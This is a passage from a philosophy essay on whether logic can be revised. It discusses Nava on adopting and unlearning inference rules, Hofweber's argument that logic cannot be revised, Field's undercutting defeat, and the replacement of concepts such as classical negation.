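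Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, replies that learning a rule takes time. A beginner at chess works out where her knight can go from the rule she has memorised. She reasons that an empty square is two up and one across, so the knight can move there. After enough practice she sees the moves at once, and in Nava's terms she can use the rule only then. Until then she reaches the same results in several steps, using rules she already has.

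Logic can work in the same way. Suppose Irene uses modus ponens only with conditionals that contain no further conditionals, as McGee recommends, and wants to learn the unrestricted rule. She believes that a Republican will win, and that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. She can reason as follows:

1. "A Republican will win" is true, and "if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true. (From her two beliefs.)
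2. If those two sentences are true, then "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true. (An instance of the statement of unrestricted modus ponens.)
3. "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true. (From 1 and 2, by her restricted rule.)
4. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. (From 3.)

Her restricted rule is enough for line 3, because the only conditionals in line 2 are inside sentences that line 2 mentions. Once she has worked through enough cases like this, she will make the inference in one step. This is a good answer to Boghossian and Wright, since Irene reads the statement with her own restricted "if" and still learns something new from it. It doesn't help Harry, who has no universal instantiation, and Nava accepts that such a person could not adopt the rule. But nobody who argues about logic is in Harry's position. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) similarly deny that Kripke's regress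 affects the rules that matter for disputes about revising logic.

### Giving a rule up

Most people who want to change logic want to drop or restrict a rule, not adopt a new one. Fairbank and Hlobil note that the adoption problem concerns only new principles. Fiore's *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* (2022) argues that the problem does not make logic unrevisable. Harry's trouble adopting a rule he lacks is no reason to think we must keep the rules we have.

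Nava constructs an argument that would connect the two. If we need modus ponens and universal instantiation whenever we learn a rule from a statement, then anyone who dropped one of them could no longer learn rules in this way. That would be a severe handicap, so perhaps nobody should drop them. Nava answers that Irene managed with a restricted rule, and that all the serious proposals are for restrictions. The argument would also fail to protect classical logic, because Irene's reasoning relies on the rules that take us from a sentence to the claim that it is true and back again. If we had to keep those rules in full, we would have to change some other part of classical logic to avoid the paradoxes about truth.

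Boghossian and Wright also argue against dropping modus ponens entirely. Suppose a scientist has evidence that she will avoid trouble if she never uses the rule again. To act on this, she has to reason: "If an inference is an instance of modus ponens, I should avoid it. This inference is an instance of modus ponens. So I should avoid it." She would be using modus ponens to obey the ban on it. They allow that she could restrict the rule instead, but point out that the restricted rule would still apply without exception wherever its conditions were met.

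Their own example of the tennis player suggests a reply to the first point. If he can act on a plan without inferring anything from it, the scientist could follow her ban in the same way, although she couldn't then state her reason for avoiding a particular inference. The point about restricted rules seems right, but someone who doubts modus ponens can accept it. She may be happy with an exceptionless rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q" when neither sentence contains a vague word.

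Unlearning a rule also takes time. Some logicians restrict universal instantiation to names that refer to something, which blocks the inference from "everything exists" to "Pegasus exists". On Nava's account, a person who accepts the restriction will keep making such inferences for a while, but will take back the conclusion when she notices that "Pegasus" is an empty name. Her policy is to reject all such inferences, and she uses universal instantiation to apply it to the one she has just made. The restricted rule allows this because that inference exists. Eventually the habit fades. Nora's habit of using tonk never fades, but she does much the same thing when she reads her card and ignores what she has inferred.

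### Hofweber's puzzle

A person may be able to give up a rule without having any reason to. In *The unrevisability of logic*, Hofweber (2021) asks whether someone could ever have better reasons, by her own standards, for changing her logic than for keeping it. He finds an apparently compelling argument on each side.

Hofweber starts from his own case. He reasons classically, and he accepts both rules for "true". His friend Iris, an intuitionist, urges him to stop inferring p from "not not p". Whatever her reasons, he thinks he can answer like this:

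1. Suppose "not not p" is true.
2. Not not p. (From 1, by the rule for removing "is true".)
3. p. (From 2, by double negation elimination, the disputed rule.)
4. "p" is true. (From 3, by the rule for adding "is true".)
5. So if "not not p" is true, then "p" is true. (By conditional proof, from the supposition in line 1.)

Since p could be any sentence, double negation elimination always preserves truth. The argument is rule-circular, but it has no premises. Hofweber thinks nothing could be more certain, since even a mathematical theorem depends on mathematical assumptions as well as deduction. He can give a similar argument for each of his rules, including modus ponens.

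The opposing argument is that the same rules prove every sentence. Curry's paradox shows this without using "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists".

1. Suppose C is true.
2. If C is true, then Santa Claus exists. (From 1, because this is what C says.)
3. Santa Claus exists. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. If C is true, then Santa Claus exists. (By conditional proof. This no longer depends on the supposition in line 1.)
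5. C is true. (From 4, because line 4 is C.)
6. Santa Claus exists. (From 4 and 5, by modus ponens.)

Any other sentence could take the place of "Santa Claus exists". Hofweber isn't sure that the ordinary English "if" obeys the classical rules, but the liar sentence causes the same trouble with "not" and "true". So it seems that at least one of his rules must be invalid and that he ought to replace it.

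Many philosophers would blame the rules for "true", as Scharp does. Hofweber replies that he finds these rules as compelling as the others and can prove them valid in the same way. He also notices that he could use one Curry sentence to prove that he should not revise his logic and another to prove that he should.

This seems to undermine the proof he gave to Iris. If he replaces "Santa Claus exists" with "double negation elimination is invalid", he can prove that too with his rules. He considers the proof of validity stronger, because the paradox needs a premise about which sentence C is. But anyone can check that premise by reading the sentence, so it is hard to see how needing it could make much difference.

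### Whether a rival undercuts the proof

In 2020, Hartry Field proposed a different way to resist the proof. It relies on undercutting defeat, in which a belief loses its support because its basis turns out not to be a good reason for it. If Pete tells you that the shop is shut and Sue, who is more reliable, tells you that it is open, you have a stronger reason to believe that it is open. If Sue instead tells you that Pete makes things up, she undercuts what he said without saying anything about the shop.

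According to Hofweber, Field's example is the old argument that the Earth cannot be moving because we see things fall in a straight line. If the Earth turns, a stone dropped from a tower turns with it, so its fall still looks straight. Once somebody had suggested this, people could no longer refute the theory that the Earth moves by watching stones fall, even if they had no evidence for that theory. Field says that the old practice "is defeated by the suggestion of a new theory". Similarly, he thinks that once intuitionists have proposed a reasonable alternative, a classical reasoner can no longer rely on double negation elimination to refute them and has to argue by rules that both sides accept.

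Hofweber calls this a complete overreaction. He thinks an alternative defeats a belief only if we have good reason to think the alternative is true. Otherwise, philosophers' suggestions that we live in a simulation or that our memories are unreliable would already have defeated most of our beliefs. He says that if someone told him to stop thinking and follow his gut, he would think about the advice and reject it, without first looking for a neutral way to decide between thought and gut feeling. He admits that a reasonable suggestion can slightly weaken a belief based on perception. But he says a proof from no premises is conclusive, so a fully rational person who had one would dismiss the challenge.

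Hofweber is surely right that a mathematician need not give up double negation elimination just because intuitionists exist. But the proof he offers Iris is much weaker than an ordinary mathematical proof. The falling stone was useless as evidence because it would look the same on either theory. Hofweber's proof has the same defect, since any rule a person uses will pass his test, even Giaquinto's rule for inferring "all snow is white" from any statement. So the proof gives Iris no reason to change her mind, and it should not reassure Hofweber much either, even if nobody had ever suggested an alternative.

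### Valid rules with exceptions

Hofweber thinks we can keep all the rules, accept that Curry's argument uses them correctly, and still refuse to believe its conclusion that Santa Claus exists. He compares "valid rules preserve truth" to "bears are dangerous". The second is true even though a declawed cub is not dangerous. If you hear that there is a bear nearby, you may infer that you are in danger. If you then learn that it is a declawed cub, you may no longer infer this, though you still believe that bears are dangerous and that one is nearby.

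On this view, a valid rule preserves truth in general but may have exceptions. We are fully entitled to whatever we derive by such rules until we notice that an argument leads to both a statement and its negation. We then lose our entitlement to the conclusion of that argument, but not to the rules. For example, someone who first meets Curry's paradox is entitled to believe that Santa Claus exists until she sees that she could have shown in the same way that he does not.

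Hofweber argues that people already reason like this. Paradoxes about truth have been known for some 2,500 years, yet few people feel pressure to stop using the word "true". When shown Curry's argument, they accept each step, reject the conclusion, and don't start to doubt modus ponens elsewhere. This is decent evidence about how people reason, though people may also keep using a faulty concept or rule because they know which uses to avoid.

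Hofweber's view has an advantage over logics that restrict the chaining of inferences. If chaining is sometimes invalid, mathematicians need assurance that it is safe in mathematics, and it is hard to see how they could argue for that without chaining. Hofweber says they may rely on chaining by default and need no assurance unless they run into a paradox.

It is harder to say when a contradiction should count against an assumption. A student who supposes that there is a largest prime number and derives a contradiction is right to give up the supposition. Faced with the liar sentence, Hofweber keeps both his rules and his belief about what the sentence says, and dismisses the argument instead. By that standard, perhaps Frege could have said in 1902 that Basic Law V holds in general, refused to accept Russell's contradiction, and continued with volume two. Hofweber says that this question about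 contradictions needs more attention. It matters to someone who doubts "if", because she wants to know whether a contradiction in its rules would be a reason to give them up or only a reason to ignore one argument.

Hofweber also concedes more to her than his title suggests. She doubts that modus ponens is valid in the usual sense, which allows no exceptions. He agrees that the classical rules and the rules for "true" cannot all be valid in that sense. He advises her to keep using modus ponens and to watch for exceptions, which she could do without giving up her doubt.

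### Could a tonk user say the same?

Nora can copy Hofweber's proof for both of tonk's rules, much as Wright's tonk user copied Boghossian's argument. Her proofs use no premises, so by Hofweber's standards they should give her more support than counting apples does.

He also holds that people are entitled by default to the rules they find compelling. So when Nora derives "2 + 2 = 5", she might say that tonk's rules are valid in general, that this particular argument leads to a contradiction, and that she does not accept its conclusion.

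Hofweber could reply that tonk's rules do not preserve truth even in general. Liar and Curry sentences are rare and peculiar, but ordinary false sentences are common, and tonk lets us infer any of them from any truth. This is a real difference between tonk and modus ponens. But Nora can discover it only by comparing what she infers by tonk with what she learns in other ways, and Hofweber denies that such evidence could outweigh a proof from no premises. If it can outweigh the proof in her case, it could also do so in ours.

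His rule about contradictions gives him a better reply. Whenever Nora uses tonk to get from A to B, she could have used it to get from A to "not B". For example, she could have inferred "grass is not green" from "snow is white" as easily as "grass is green". Once she notices this, she is no longer entitled to any conclusion she reaches this way. She may still call the rules valid, but they will never entitle her to believe anything new, so this is hardly different from giving them up. Modus ponens is in a much better position, because nothing in Boghossian's inference about the concert would equally support the conclusion that Argerich is not playing.

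Hofweber says his argument would carry over to many other starting logics, but not all, so he need not defend tonk. Still, the comparison suggests that we can keep "if" because it causes trouble only in a few odd cases. We know this from long experience of reasoning with it, not from the proof that modus ponens is valid, which looks just like Nora's. Suppose someone derived a contradiction from the rules for "if" alone. We could set it aside if it involved only sentences that nobody normally uses, as Hofweber does with Curry's paradox, but we would need another concept if it affected every conditional.

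### Replacing a concept

Hofweber explains revising a logic as changing concepts. If he followed Iris's advice, he would replace classical negation with intuitionistic negation. Suppose he has shown that a contradiction follows if no number has a certain property. Classical negation would let him conclude that some number has it, but with intuitionistic negation he could conclude only that it is not the case that none does. He would have to find a number with the property before concluding that there is one.

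Abandoning a concept is different from changing a belief. Someone who stops believing that the Earth stands still thinks the old belief was false, but a convert to intuitionistic negation need not think that his old inferences were invalid. Double negation elimination may have been valid for his old concept. He has stopped using that concept, much as a person who rejects "boche" stops using the word.

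The proof that Hofweber gives Iris does not address this possibility. At best it shows that double negation elimination is valid for the negation he uses now. Iris could grant that and still say he would do better with a different negation. Similarly, the rule that IV means four is correct for Roman numerals, but this was no reason to keep using them.

Boghossian and Wright consider whether we might replace a logical concept for the kind of reason we might replace a geometrical one. Perhaps Euclid's axioms are true of his concepts of point and line, Riemann's axioms are true of his own, and physicists have to choose which concepts to use to describe space. They doubt that logic is like this, because we can separate pure geometry from its application to physical space, but they see no such separation in logic. If we think with classical negation, double negation elimination is valid for the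 real world as well as for thought, and if we think with intuitionistic negation, it is valid for neither. They also ask why a rule's success in theories of the actual world should make us trust it when we reason about situations in which the laws of physics fail.

These are good objections to choosing logical concepts by experiment, but they do not apply to replacing a concept because it is incoherent. Tonk's incoherence gives Nora an excellent reason to replace it that does not depend on physics.

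Boghossian and Wright do not think we can seriously have this worry about "if". They say that "if" seems a perfectly good concept and that we could hardly think without it, but the mathematics teacher of 1900 would have said that "set" seemed a perfectly good concept too. They also find it almost incoherent to suggest that we know only that "if p, then p" is true if "if" is a legitimate concept. This qualified claim is awkward, since it uses a conditional to express a doubt about conditionals, but the doubter could use "not both" instead.

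Logical concepts are hard to replace gradually in practice. Hofweber cannot add intuitionistic negation to his language and try it out alongside classical negation, because the rules for the two words would make them interchangeable. He has to stop using classical negation, presumably by Nava's method of catching himself and taking back the conclusion. So he has to decide, while still reasoning classically, whether to switch.

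He can do this without undermining himself. Every rule of ordinary intuitionistic logic is also a rule of classical logic, so if Iris argues only by her own rules, he will accept every step and can reject her conclusion only by rejecting a premise. But an argument for switching back might use double negation elimination, which a convert would no longer accept. Someone who thinks we should restrict modus ponens is in the same position as Iris. As long as she argues only by the restricted rule, people who accept the unrestricted one cannot object to any of her inferences.
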